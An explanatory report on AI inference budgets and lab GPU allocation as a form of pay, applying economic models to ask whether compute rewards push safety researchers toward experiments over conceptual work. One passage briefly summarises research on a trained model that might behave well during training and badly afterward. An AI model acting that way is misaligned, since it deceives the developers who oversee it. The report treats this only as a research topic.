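# Inference budgets as compensation and their effect on safety researchers' incentives

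## What an inference budget is and how labs divide their computing power

An inference budget is the amount of AI model use, measured in dollars or units of text, that a worker or team may consume in a given period. In 2026 some technology companies began to present these budgets as part of an engineer's pay, alongside salary and stock. The laboratories that build the most capable models have rationed computing power among their staff for much longer. Both practices affect AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. These researchers need computing power for their work, but it can also be a perk and a sign of status. This raises the question of whether it leads them to favor projects that use a lot of computing power over safety work that needs very little.

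### Training, inference and tokens

A language model is a program whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers. In training, a developer runs huge amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the model predicts the text well. Inference comes afterward, when someone gives the trained model a question or task and it computes an answer. Both run on graphics processing units, or GPUs, chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. The industry calls this processing power "compute". Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of findings from a research group that tracks the industry, puts the price of an AI chip at tens of thousands of dollars. Demand still exceeded supply in November 2026. The same list reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of that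 year.

Models read and write text in tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word, and companies that sell access to models charge by the token. In October 2026, GPT-6.1 Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model, cost $1 per million input tokens, which the user sends, and $5 per million output tokens, which the model writes (Willison, 2026). Output includes the model's reasoning as well as its final answer, so the bill depends heavily on how much effort the user asks for. Willison, a programmer, routinely tests models by asking them to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. At the highest effort setting, the drawing cost about 11 cents, or about 22,000 output tokens at Terra's price.

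A cost of 11 cents is too small to worry an employer, but costs become significant with agents, which are AI systems that work through long tasks by themselves. An agent reads files, runs commands, checks the results and tries again. At each step it may have to reread much of what came before, and one user can run several agents at once.

### Model use and experiment time are separate resources

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August 2026 the company's median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of inference a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those rates come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a year. The figures use the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, which may differ from its own costs, and "researcher" means anyone in the research organization, including managers and infrastructure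 staff. Even so, the median is in the range of a professional salary. OpenAI's November follow-up, *The jagged frontier*, tracks agent usage relative to human labor costs, which is the natural comparison for treating inference as compensation.

At the start of 2026, the median researcher still used coding agents only modestly. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study by OpenAI employees and paid contractors, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that the median researcher's monthly output tokens rose more than 50-fold between November 2025 and June 2026. For the median employee in a legal role, they rose 13-fold. Tokens measure use, and a person can use a tool heavily without getting much done.

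All of that is spending on assistants. Experiment compute is the processor time a project needs to train or test the models it studies. If a researcher wants to know whether a new training method makes a model more honest, an agent can write the code for the experiment in an afternoon, and the cost falls on the researcher's inference budget. The training run then occupies a block of GPUs for days, and those GPUs come out of an allocation that the team has had to secure. Experiment compute can include inference as well as training. A project that sends a finished model 50,000 test questions uses only inference, but this counts as experiment compute because the project is studying the model.

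The two resources also affect each other. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter rose to a record in August 2026, alongside the adoption of its coding agent, Codex. The company adds that its available compute had also grown, so Codex cannot account for the whole rise. If Codex did contribute, a generous inference budget makes compute for experiments scarcer, because researchers who can prepare experiments faster want to run more of them. OpenAI expects that compute may limit progress more once other bottlenecks shrink.

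### How OpenAI shares out its GPUs

Business Insider reported in 2025 that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's cofounder and president, described the job of allocating GPUs as "pain and suffering". In Brockman's account, senior leadership decides how much capacity goes to research and how much to products such as ChatGPT. The heads of research then divide the research share among teams and projects. Below them, a small group moves GPUs from projects that are winding down to projects that are starting up.

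*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune investigation of what became of a pledge to one safety team, reports that OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter. Between the quarterly meetings, a researcher with a new project could request "flex" compute, meaning GPU capacity beyond the budget, which executives would approve or deny. In the cases Kahn's sources described, the vice president of research delivered the decision, and the chief technology officer helped make it.

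Suppose a safety researcher has an idea in the second month of a quarter. The researcher can start work the same day using the inference budget, with agents drafting code and searching for earlier results. A trial on a small model may fit inside the team's existing allocation. A full-scale test probably won't, so the researcher must either apply for flex compute or wait for the next round, when the research heads will weigh the project against everyone else's. At that point the idea needs an influential sponsor as well as merit.

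This description combines two accounts from different years, one of which relies on anonymous sources, and the procedure may have changed since. The people involved have changed. According to *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner*, Brockman has taken day-to-day control of all four of the company's arms, including Codex and the consumer and enterprise businesses.

The competition has not eased, according to Brockman. In Key Context's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, recorded at the launch of the GPT-5.5 model, he said that OpenAI had been short of compute for many years and that every team has people whose productivity depends directly on how much they get. "The most intense internal conversations we have are about that allocation," he said. This is partly salesmanship, since the interviewer had just asked about a rival's hint that OpenAI was spending recklessly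 on data centers, and scarcity is the obvious defense. But his account agrees with what Kahn's sources described from lower in the organization, and they had no such reason to say it.

OpenAI's own data show how quickly GPUs can move from one kind of work to another. On August 7, 2026, the company tightened security around Astra, then a new model, after preliminary evidence that it might have critical hacking capabilities. OpenAI analyzed a set of reinforcement learning jobs, which train models by rewarding good results. Within those jobs, the GPU allocation for Astra-class work fell by 59.2 percent over the following week. Allocation to other classes of model rose by 17.2 percent, enough to offset about 85 percent of the drop. If a team leaves part of its share idle, others will probably want to use it.

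Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes that the public be able to track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how labs allocate compute. The company included a snapshot of its own figures and said it plans to embed outside evaluators to monitor such metrics. If other labs did the same, outsiders could compare how they divide their computing power. But a percentage would reveal less than Brockman's remarks do about how researchers compete for that power inside a lab.

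### Tool, perk or pay

The same inference budget of $600 a day can be a tool, a perk or pay. It is a tool when the employer provides it because the job requires it, as a hospital provides a surgeon with an operating theater. It is a perk when it also makes people want the job, because they enjoy using it or expect it to help their careers. It is pay when the worker controls it. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has proposed giving engineers tokens on top of their salaries. His proposal uses the language of pay, but the tokens would be pay in this sense only if the engineers controlled them.

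An inference budget is more like compensation if the worker can choose how to use the tokens, keep any left at the end of the month or their value in cash, use them on a private project, and take them to another employer. A salary meets all of these conditions. Flex compute at OpenAI, as Kahn describes it, meets none of them, because a researcher requests it for a project and an executive can refuse.

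Yet flex compute can still be a perk, even though the lab owns the GPUs. A researcher who runs an experiment on a scale that few universities could afford gains results, perhaps a well-known paper, and a reputation that lasts after a change of employer. For safety researchers, compute seems more likely to work as a reward in this way than through personal ownership, because experiment compute is so closely tied to particular projects. The categories also overlap in the other direction. Workers may in practice use a personal token allowance entirely for their employer's work, which makes it a tool even if the employer advertises it as compensation.

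### Safety work that needs GPUs and safety work that does not

Safety projects vary widely in how much computing power they need. Compute-heavy safety work requires large training runs, many model calls or large-scale analysis of models, while conceptual safety work advances mainly through definitions, arguments, threat analysis or proofs.

An example of the first kind is *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper that OpenAI's Superalignment team released in December 2023. The team wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. It used a small model in place of the human supervisor, trained a large model on the small one's imperfect answers, and measured how much the large model outperformed the small one. A single pair of models would show little, so the team repeated the training with models of many sizes and on many tasks. According to Kahn, the team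 succeeded in getting a less powerful model to control a more powerful one, but one of Kahn's sources said that a lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is a conceptual counterpart. It examines when a trained model might develop an objective that differs from the one its developers trained it on, and what could make such a model behave well during training and badly afterward. The paper offers terms, distinctions and arguments but no experiments, and a laptop would have been enough to write it.

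These rough cost estimates for each kind of project rest on illustrative assumptions, not records of what either paper cost. Suppose the compute-heavy project uses 100 GPUs for eight weeks, each GPU costs $30,000, and the lab spreads that price over four years, or 208 weeks. The chips then cost 100 × $30,000 × 8/208, or about $115,000, before electricity, networking and buildings. With 1,000 GPUs, they cost $1.15 million. Suppose also that either project takes three people six months, at a full cost of $300,000 per person per year. Labor then costs $450,000, which is nearly the whole expense of the conceptual project. In the compute-heavy project, the chips cost about a quarter as much as labor at the smaller scale and more than twice as much at the larger.

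Conceptual work is not cheap overall, but almost none of its cost is for GPUs assigned in the allocation rounds. The researchers who do it therefore have no reason to join the conversations that Brockman called the most intense in the company.

Conceptual researchers can use an inference budget, for example to search the literature or look for holes in an argument, but most agent use at OpenAI is for other work. When the company sorted its researchers' agent tokens by type of activity, research and infrastructure code was the dominant category in January 2026. By August, technical help and the monitoring of runs had also grown notably, while high-level planning remained a minimal fraction. Planning may take fewer tokens than code, so these shares are weak evidence of where agents are most valuable. They do suggest that people who run experiments currently have much more use for an inference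 budget than conceptual researchers do.

### What falling prices do to a fixed budget

Any figure in dollars needs a date, because the price of inference is dropping very fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, which are standardized tests of AI performance in mathematics, science and games of skill. They estimate that this cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In one of their examples, scoring 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions cost $0.30 per question in January 2025 and $0.0004 per question less than 18 months later. At those prices, a researcher's bill for running 10,000 such questions would fall from $3,000 to $4.

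If prices fall by 47 percent in a quarter, a dollar buys 1/0.53, or about 1.89, times as much as before. After four quarters at that rate, it buys about 13 times as much. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a slower decline, with the price of a given benchmark level falling between 5-fold and 10-fold a year. The table applies each rate to a budget of $100,000 a year.

| Yearly fall in price | Work the budget buys after one year | After two years | Cost, after two years, of what $100,000 first bought |
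|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 5 times as much | 25 times | $4,000 |
| 10-fold | 10 times as much | 100 times | $1,000 |
| 13-fold | 13 times as much | 169 times | about $590 |

Even the lowest rate greatly changes the budget, but the decline is uneven. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), the full report behind the Epoch estimate, gives the 47 percent as an average. Roodman and Bye's summary shows the price falling 75-fold a year when models first reach a given level of performance and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They also warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what people pay in practice. Days of agent work on a messy research problem may well get cheaper more slowly than exam questions. If an employer grants a fixed number of tokens, the employer keeps the savings from any fall in the price per token, and the worker gains only if the tokens come from a better model.

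Researchers have not spent less as prices have fallen. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson finds that growth rate in recent use by the company's researchers, valued at the API prices charged to outside customers. At that rate, a median of $600 a day would reach $4,800 in three months. A researcher whose allowance stayed at $600 could then buy nearly twice as much as at the start of the quarter, but the allowance would be a much weaker mark of standing because it would be an eighth of what the typical colleague was using.

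The price of compute for experiments is falling more slowly than the cost of AI assistance. By Roodman and Bye's comparison, the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen six times faster than the price of computing power, which is what a training run needs. Over a year or two, then, an assistant of any fixed quality becomes nearly free while a block of GPUs for a large experiment stays expensive, so researchers will still have to argue for the GPUs.

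## What economic theory predicts when a work resource is also a reward

A researcher who has to argue for GPUs may start choosing projects partly because they make GPUs easier to justify. Economists have no standard model of inference budgets, but they have long studied equipment, amenities and titles that both serve the employer and please the worker. Four mechanisms from that literature apply to computing power: workers accept lower pay for job features they value, shift effort toward whatever the employer measures and rewards, compete for rank, and choose employers whose perks suit them.

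### Paying for compute through a lower salary

Rosen (1974), in *Hedonic Prices and Implicit Markets*, treated goods as bundles of characteristics that buyers cannot separate, so the price of each bundle contains an implicit price for every characteristic. Rosen later applied the idea to jobs. Williams (2015), in *Equalizing wage differentials*, a set of MIT lecture notes, explains that a worker sells labor and at the same time buys the attributes of the job, and the wage is the net of the two transactions. Employers have to pay more to attract people to a job with an unpleasant feature and can pay less for a job with a pleasant one. This difference in pay is called a compensating differential.

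Rosen's example was a choice between a clean workplace and a dusty one, but the same reasoning applies to GPUs. Suppose a researcher would be equally happy with $400,000 at a lab with plenty of compute and $430,000 at a lab with little. The $30,000 difference is the researcher's personal differential, which Rosen calls Z. Z varies from person to person, but everyone faces the same market pay gap. If compute-rich labs pay $20,000 less for similar work, this researcher joins one and is better off by the equivalent of $10,000. A conceptual researcher with a Z of $2,000 takes the higher salary elsewhere. The market gap therefore measures only how much compute is worth to someone who is indifferent between the two offers, and many people at the compute-rich lab may value it far more.

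None of this changes how a researcher works after signing. The lower salary is the same whether the GPUs are busy or idle, so the researcher has no financial reason to use more of them than the work requires.

The theory is hard to test with wage data. Williams describes a 1980 review by Charles Brown that found clear support in some studies and too many exceptions in others. A common explanation is that able workers take part of their higher earning power as better conditions instead of salary, so good pay and good conditions appear together in the data. Lavetti (2023), in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*, reports that estimates still face credibility problems, even with data that follow workers over time. The same difficulty is likely at AI labs. If the most sought-after researchers receive both the largest salaries and the most GPUs, a simple comparison will suggest that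 researchers don't accept lower salaries in exchange for compute, even if they all do. Scott Stern's study of scientists' wages reduces this problem by comparing several job offers made to the same person.

### A perk that people enjoy by working

Compute differs from clean air because a researcher enjoys it mainly by using it for work. Marino and Zabojnik (2006), in *Work-Related Perks, Agency Problems, and Optimal Incentive Contracts*, model perks of this type, such as corporate jets and good offices, which raise output and also give pleasure. In their model the worker adds effort until the burden of a little more equals

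bβ(1 + qm) + γq − pθq.

Here q is the amount of the perk. The first term is the worker's share b of extra output, where β is the worker's productivity and m is the perk's effect on it. The second term is enjoyment, which grows with the amount of the perk and with how much the worker likes it, γ. The last term is the part p of the running cost θ that the employer charges to the worker.

In the model, people work harder without a bonus because they enjoy the perk. An employer may therefore gain from providing it even when it costs more than the combined value of the extra output and the worker's enjoyment. Marino and Zabojnik also find that the perk is most valuable to an employer when output is uncertain and performance is hard to monitor, which describes safety research well. They find that the employer should set p at zero, so that the worker pays nothing extra to use the perk more intensively.

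They also rule out paying people more for using the perk more. If pay rose with a computer's electricity bill, they note, an employee would leave the computer on. A lab that bases next year's GPU grants on this year's use comes close to that arrangement.

However, the worker in this model has only one task. A safety researcher who can choose between running experiments and analyzing threats enjoys the GPUs only while running experiments, so even a free budget with no conditions could change the balance between the two.

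### Rewarding the part of a job that is easy to measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides economists' main model of a job with several tasks. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to students' test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well but miss curiosity and creative thinking. The multitask problem is that a teacher's time is limited, so a bonus for test scores draws effort away from the skills that the tests miss.

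Suppose the employer can measure task 1 with some error and cannot measure task 2 at all. The best rate of reward for measured performance on task 1 is then

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)].

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how doing more of one task affects the burden of the other. The worker's aversion to risk is r, and the error in the measure is σ₁².

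In an example where B₁, C₁₁, C₂₂ and rσ₁² all equal 1, the best rate is 0.5 if the tasks do not affect each other (C₁₂ = 0). If they compete for the worker's attention (C₁₂ = 0.5) and are equally valuable, the rate falls to about 0.29. With C₁₂ still at 0.5, the rate is zero if the unmeasured task is twice as valuable as the measured one, and negative if it is three times as valuable, which means the employer should discourage the measured task. If work on one task makes the other easier (C₁₂ = −0.5) and the two are equally valuable, the best rate is about 0.86.

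For a safety team, the effect of rewarding experiments depends largely on how experiments affect conceptual work. Experiments can show a researcher which definitions are confused and which threats are implausible, in which case rewarding them also helps conceptual work. If experiments mostly take time the researcher would have spent thinking, the same reward does harm.

Holmstrom and Milgrom draw a stronger conclusion about tasks that are both essential and impossible to measure. In their example, a home remodeling contractor has to finish on time, which the owner can check, and pay attention to detail, which the contract cannot specify. The job is worth nothing without attention to detail. If the contractor can move effort freely between the two, even a small bonus for punctuality draws all the effort away from detail. The best contract therefore pays a fixed amount. This result depends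 on their assumption that people enjoy working up to a point, so a contractor on fixed pay still works and is willing to divide the time as the owner asks. Threat analysis might be essential in this sense if a team without it would run careful experiments on a danger that did not matter.

This model can apply even if a lab pays no cash bonuses. GPU-hours are easy to count, and experiments produce charts and trained models that executives can look at before a budget meeting. A researcher who spends a month finding that a proposed safety argument fails may have only a short memo to present.

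### Computing power as a mark of rank

People also care about having more than their colleagues. Frank (1984) shows that if workers value relative income and can choose their coworkers, wages within a firm will vary less than productivity. In effect, workers at the top accept pay below the value of what they produce in exchange for their rank. Frank's argument concerns income, but colleagues can also compare GPU allocations, perhaps more easily than salaries, which are often private.

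Moldovanu, Sela and Shi (2007), in *Contests for Status*, analyze how an organization can use rank to make people work harder. Contestants choose how much effort to make, and the organizer sorts them into classes by performance. The value of belonging to a class is the number of people in lower classes minus the number in higher ones. If a lab puts one member of a five-person team in a top class and the rest in a lower class, the top member gets 4 and each of the others gets −1. If it ranks all five separately, the values are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The values always add up to zero because one person can rise only if someone else falls.

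Doubling everyone's GPUs would therefore not change anyone's status, although it might help their research. Moldovanu and colleagues prove that the best division into status classes always puts one person alone in the top class. When high ability is fairly common and status does not depend too closely on money, they find that many narrow classes produce the most effort. They suggest that status can then replace money as a motivator, and give scientific research institutions as an example.

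The contest helps the organizer only if it ranks people on something the organizer wants more of. Besley adds in *Status Incentives* that a status reward must be scarce and must follow a clear rule that gives it only to the deserving. High rank by compute use is scarce, but it may easily go to people who do not deserve it. In the model, contestants limit their effort because it is a burden to them, but researchers have no such reason to limit their use of tokens and GPU time, because the employer pays. In the extreme case, called tokenmaxxing, people use as many tokens as possible because use itself earns praise or rank.

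### Who joins and who stays

A perk can change a team's research by changing who joins and who leaves, even if no individual works differently. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 1996) studied the Safelite Glass Corporation, which moved its windshield installers from hourly wages to pay per piece in 1994 and 1995. Lazear reasoned that under an hourly wage with a minimum standard, the fastest installers earn no more than the rest and tend to leave for employers who will pay them more. Pay per piece gives them a reason to stay, and a guaranteed minimum means slower installers have no reason to leave. The published version (Lazear, 2000) reports a 44 percent rise in output per worker. About half of that rise came from changes in who joined and who left, according to *Bonus Culture* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2013).

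Windshield installations are easy to count, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to research. The sorting should still occur wherever a new reward suits some people better than others. Suppose a team has five experimenters who spend 70 percent of their time on experiments and five conceptual researchers who spend 30 percent, for an average of 50 percent. The lab then holds salaries down and spends the savings on GPUs. Two conceptual researchers leave because they have lost pay and gained nothing they value, and two experimenters replace them. The average rises to 58 percent, although nobody has switched projects. An employer may intend this kind of sorting. Marino and Zabojnik (2006), in *A Rent Extraction View of Employee Discounts and Benefits*, argue that bundling perks with cash lets a firm profit from differences in taste that only the workers know about.

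Bénabou and Tirole combine sorting with the multitask problem. In their model, employers compete for workers without knowing in advance how skilled each one is at the measurable task. Strong rewards for that task appeal most to skilled workers, so each employer raises its rewards to attract them, and its rivals have to follow. With perfect competition, the rewards always end up stronger than is best for society, and workers put too little effort into unmeasured work. If GPUs attract the best experimenters, an AI lab that saw the problem and cut its GPU rewards alone could lose those researchers to a competitor.

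The conclusion depends on how workers differ. Bénabou and Tirole find that competition is helpful or neutral when workers are equally skilled at the measurable task but differ in their ethical motivation for the unmeasured one. Safety researchers surely differ in both skill and motivation, so the model cannot be used to determine whether competition among labs makes their incentives worse.

### A worked example

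A small model can show how much a reward for compute might matter. A researcher divides 10 units of effort between experiments, x, and conceptual work, y, and judges the total value of the work to be √x + √y. Because of the square roots, each additional unit of effort on the same kind of work adds less value than the one before. The best division is 5 and 5.

Now suppose the researcher's future budget and standing depend on visible compute use, so that experiments bring a personal benefit as well as knowledge. The weight on √x rises to 1.5. The researcher maximizes 1.5√x + √y by setting x/y equal to 1.5², or 2.25, which gives about 6.9 units to experiments and 3.1 to conceptual work.

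The size of the loss depends on the work's true value. If the researcher's original judgment was correct, the value falls from 4.47 to 4.39, about 2 percent, which few labs would notice. But suppose conceptual work is worth twice as much as the researcher thought, so that the true value is √x + 2√y.

| Division of effort | Experiments | Conceptual work | Value if the truth is √x + 2√y |
|---|---|---|---|
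| Best | 2 | 8 | 7.07 |
| Researcher's own judgment | 5 | 5 | 6.71 |
| With a reward for compute use | 6.9 | 3.1 | 6.14 |

The total loss is about 13 percent. Roughly two fifths of it comes from the researcher's mistaken judgment, which predates the reward, and the rest comes from the reward. A researcher can also make the opposite mistake and undervalue experiments. In that case, if the true value is 2√x + √y, the reward corrects the error and raises the value from 6.71 to 7.02.

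The same division of effort can also be optimal. Suppose there is no reward for using compute, but better access to it makes experiments 1.5 times as productive. The true value is then 1.5√x + √y, which is again highest at 6.9 and 3.1. So if a safety team moves toward experiments after receiving more GPUs, the move alone doesn't show whether the team has become distracted or more effective.

### Telling distortion from productivity

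The lab could test the two explanations by keeping the budget the same size but changing its conditions, such as by promising a team a fixed number of GPU-hours for two years, regardless of how many it uses. If researchers had been running experiments to protect their next allocation, they would return toward 5 and 5, whereas if compute had made their experiments more productive, they would stay at 6.9 and 3.1.

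Both causes can operate together. If compute makes experiments 1.5 times as productive and the reward multiplies their weight by 1.5 again, the researcher spends about 8.4 units on experiments. Removing the condition lowers this to 6.9. Of the increase over the original 5 units, the reward therefore accounts for 1.4 and productivity for 1.9. The test works only if researchers believe the promise, because a team that expects executives to look at its usage anyway will keep its usage high.

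An effect that persists when the budget is unconditional could still be a distortion. Researchers may want the status that comes with visible use, they may enjoy large experiments, or the lab may have hired people who do. A lab could test whether status is the cause by hiding individual usage from colleagues and managers. Testing for enjoyment or selection requires comparing the work directly.

A good division of effort makes the last hour spent on each kind of work equally valuable, so those are the hours to compare. With 6.9 hours spent on experiments and 3.1 on conceptual work, they are equally valuable if compute has made experiments 1.5 times as productive. If the value of x hours of experiments and y hours of conceptual work is actually √x + 2√y, another hour of conceptual work is worth three times as much as another hour of experiments. A lab could ask reviewers who do not know the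 projects' costs to compare the least promising experiment it ran with the best conceptual project it turned down.

The next table compares four possible causes of a move toward experiments, assuming that the division of effort was right beforehand.

| Cause of the move | If future budgets stop depending on use | If nobody can see individual use | Which last hour is worth more |
|---|---|---|---|
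| Researchers protect their next allocation | Move reverses | Move continues if the budget office still counts use | Conceptual |
| Researchers seek standing | Move continues | Move reverses | Conceptual |
| Compute makes experiments more productive | Move continues | Move continues | Neither |
| Researchers enjoy compute, or the lab hired people who do | Move continues | Move continues | Conceptual |

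A lab can distinguish selection from enjoyment by following the same people over time. If each researcher's division of effort stays constant while the team's average changes, hiring and departures explain the change. If compute use grew but findings did not, that would be further but weaker evidence of distortion, because a worthwhile but difficult experiment can use a lot of compute and produce no findings.

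### What to expect in a safety team

If using more compute earns researchers a larger budget, theory predicts that they will run more experiments before each allocation round and fewer afterward. It also predicts that they will make experiments larger than their questions require, for example by testing ten models when three would do. The effect should be greatest for people who can do both compute-heavy and compute-light work and consider them about equally valuable, since a modest reward is enough to change their choice. A mathematician who doesn't know how to run a training job won't take up that work for the prestige of having GPUs, but may leave or never apply.

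If compute is an ordinary amenity, researchers who care about GPUs would accept somewhat less money at labs that have them, and those who don't would gather at universities and nonprofits. In Rosen's model of goods, buyers with similar tastes likewise choose similar bundles. This sorting could leave a lab's safety team with few conceptual researchers even if the field had plenty. Whether that matters depends on how well the two groups communicate and on whether conceptual work needs access to a lab's unreleased models and plans.

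### Reasons the effect might be small

Many safety researchers chose the field because they worry about harm from AI, so they may resist a reward that leads them away from useful work. Suppose a researcher in the example gives half weight to the true value, √x + 2√y, and half to the rewarded goal, 1.5√x + √y. The researcher then chooses 4.1 units of experiments and 5.9 of conceptual work, which is better than the even division. But the researcher must know that conceptual work is worth more. Motivation does not protect someone who sincerely believes that the large experiment is the important one, and a person whose career has benefited from large experiments has some reason to believe it.

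Enthusiasm for compute may also make people work more in total, as in Marino and Zabojnik's model. If the rewarded researcher puts in 12 units of effort instead of 10 and splits them in the same proportions, the value rises from 6.14 to 6.73, slightly more than the unrewarded researcher achieved with an even split. A 20 percent increase in effort is a lot to expect from people who already work long hours, but a smaller increase would still offset part of the loss.

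Peer review addresses the source of the problem, which is that conceptual work is hard to assess. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that manufacturers who pay by the piece often monitor quality carefully as well. Colleagues can similarly check the quality of a safety team's threat analyses by reading them closely, and a lab can then reward good conceptual work directly. But if reviewers disagree about which arguments are sound, or are themselves impressed by scale, their judgments may add noise or repeat the original bias.

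Managers may already discount visible compute use. In the example, a manager who could judge conceptual work would get the best division, 2 and 8, by weighting conceptual work at 3 and experiments at 1.5. A manager who could not judge it would have to cut the weight on experiments to 0.5, below the researcher's own valuation, perhaps by charging projects for their GPUs. This conflicts with Marino and Zabojnik's advice to provide the perk for free, but they assume that the worker has no other task to neglect.

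Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe remedies that don't require precise weights. An employer can restrict the competing activity, as executives do when they approve GPU requests case by case, although a researcher may then treat each approval as a prize. The employer can also put easily measured tasks in one job and the remaining tasks in another, with strong rewards only in the first. A lab that did this would employ some conceptual researchers on fixed salaries and never compare their compute use with anyone else's. The separation would do the most harm where running experiments makes people better at conceptual work, because conceptual researchers would lose that practice.

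## Tokens and GPUs in job offers and retention packages

How much these mechanisms matter depends on what employers offer. In 2026 executives and investors talked a great deal about paying engineers in tokens, but mostly in predictions and proposals. The token policies companies adopted were much smaller than these proposals, and several were spending limits.

### The "fourth component" of pay

In February 2026, Tomasz Tunguz, a venture capitalist at Theory Ventures, wrote that technology companies were adding inference to engineers' compensation as a fourth component, after salary, bonus and options. His example added $100,000 of inference to a salary of $375,000, the 75th percentile for software engineers according to the pay-tracking site Levels.fyi. Inference would then make up 21 percent of the engineer's total cost of $475,000.

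The salary comes from market data. The $100,000 for inference matches the annual rate at which Tunguz had been spending on AI agents that worked through his to-do list. In the same post, he describes moving that work to an open-source model over a weekend, which cut the cost by 88 percent. If the engineer in his example did the same, inference would fall by $88,000 to $12,000, or about 3 percent of the total, and nobody would call that a pay cut.

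Tunguz named no company that had made such an offer, and ended by predicting that companies would probably start paying people in tokens that year. His later figures suggest that $100,000 would have been highly unusual. According to *When AI Costs More Than the Engineer* (Tunguz, 2026), by June the top 1 percent of companies were spending $89,000 a year per engineer on AI, and the median company was spending $137.

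Jensen Huang made the best-known proposal at Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026. Angelo (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang thinks $1 trillion won’t be enough*, quotes him as saying he "could totally imagine in the future" every Nvidia engineer needing an annual token budget. Engineers would earn a few hundred thousand dollars in base pay, and Huang would add tokens worth "probably half of that on top of it". At that rate, an engineer with a $300,000 salary would get about $150,000 of tokens.

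Some later coverage treated Huang's proposal as existing practice. The headline on Angelo's article presents him as already paying engineers this way, and two months later Brady (2026), in *CEOs are handing out AI tokens like paychecks*, wrote that he "is now giving" them the tokens. That same month, Allwork.Space (2026) reported that no major company had publicly implemented the idea, but it also described the offer as half of an engineer's salary in the form of tokens. That would leave the engineer with $150,000 in cash and a large token allowance at work, whereas Huang's proposal keeps the cash at $300,000.

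Huang returned to the subject that week on the All-In Podcast, where he included AI researchers. As Buntz (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO says elite engineers and AI researchers should spend at least*, Huang said that an engineer or researcher earning $500,000 should use at least $250,000 of tokens a year, and that he would be alarmed if the figure were $5,000. He was describing tokens as something the employee has to use up, which is an odd way to treat pay. He also treated tokens as a tool when he likened an engineer who avoids AI to a chip designer who insists on paper and pencil.

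Both men have a financial interest in the outcome, since Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips that produce tokens and Tunguz invests in technology startups. Buntz estimates that about 150,000 engineers in the United States earn $500,000 or more. If each used $250,000 of tokens a year, companies that sell model access would take in $37.5 billion and need chips to meet the demand. *AI token costs are forcing companies to rethink how they hire* (Chandonnet, 2026) quotes Ken Stillwell, the finance and operating chief of the software company Pega, calling the push for heavy token use "incredibly self-serving" on the part of AI companies. Huang may still be right about what engineers will need, but his remarks are better evidence of what Nvidia would like employers to do than of what employers are doing.

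### What candidates ask for

Job interviews offer better evidence that compute affects where people choose to work. Thibault Sottiaux, who works on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, said in early 2026 that candidates often asked how much dedicated inference compute they would have, according to TechSpot. Charles Lamanna, an executive vice president at Microsoft, described a candidate who made tokens a condition of joining. The Letter Two's *AI Token Budgets* (2026) adds that the candidate wanted a minimum daily amount for their team members.

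Lamanna did not disclose the amount, but he told the audience at a GeekWire event to think of $100 to hundreds of dollars a day, at the limit. Over 250 working days, $100 a day comes to $25,000 a year. In his example, an engineer who costs the company $500,000 a year asks for $100,000 of tokens and becomes three times as efficient. The company would pay 20 percent more for triple the work, but the tripling is Lamanna's assumption, and his employer, Microsoft, sells AI services.

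A candidate who asks for a compute budget for a whole team may need it to do the job, as a new department head needs equipment, but may also want the status that comes with a well-supplied team. The questions a candidate asks about compute in an interview don't show which of these motives they have, or how much salary they would give up for it.

By June 2026 the questions had become more specific. Chandonnet reports that applicants were asking about budgets at Pylon, a software company, and that an AI adviser had heard of candidates asking which tier of model they would get and whether the employer had early access to new ones. Chandonnet also writes that hiring managers were guaranteeing tokens to the most sought-after AI staff. No other available report comes closer to describing a contract term, but Chandonnet doesn't name an employer that gave such a guarantee or quote its wording. Peter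 Gostev of Arena, a startup that compares AI models, has suggested listing a token budget beside the salary range in job ads. If employers did this, researchers could measure whether jobs with larger token budgets offer lower salaries.

### What companies adopted

In February 2026, the Chinese AI company Kunlun Tech announced that all its technical staff would get access to coding tools such as Codex and Claude Code, with a subsidy of $100 a month per account, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Tokens becoming key to woo top AI talent*. Business of GTM's *Salesforce Memo Sets AI Token Budgets of $100 to $1,000* (2026) reports that in November the software company Salesforce gave sales, customer success and services staff monthly token budgets of $100 to $1,000, depending on their role.

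| Who | Amount per person | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| Tunguz | $100,000 a year | Prediction |
| Huang, keynote | Half of base pay, or $150,000 on a $300,000 salary | Proposal |
| Huang, podcast | At least $250,000 a year on pay of $500,000 | Expected use |
| Microsoft candidate | Undisclosed, but $25,000 a year or more by Lamanna's guide | Request |
| Kunlun Tech | $1,200 a year per account | Policy |
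| Salesforce | $1,200 to $12,000 a year | Policy |

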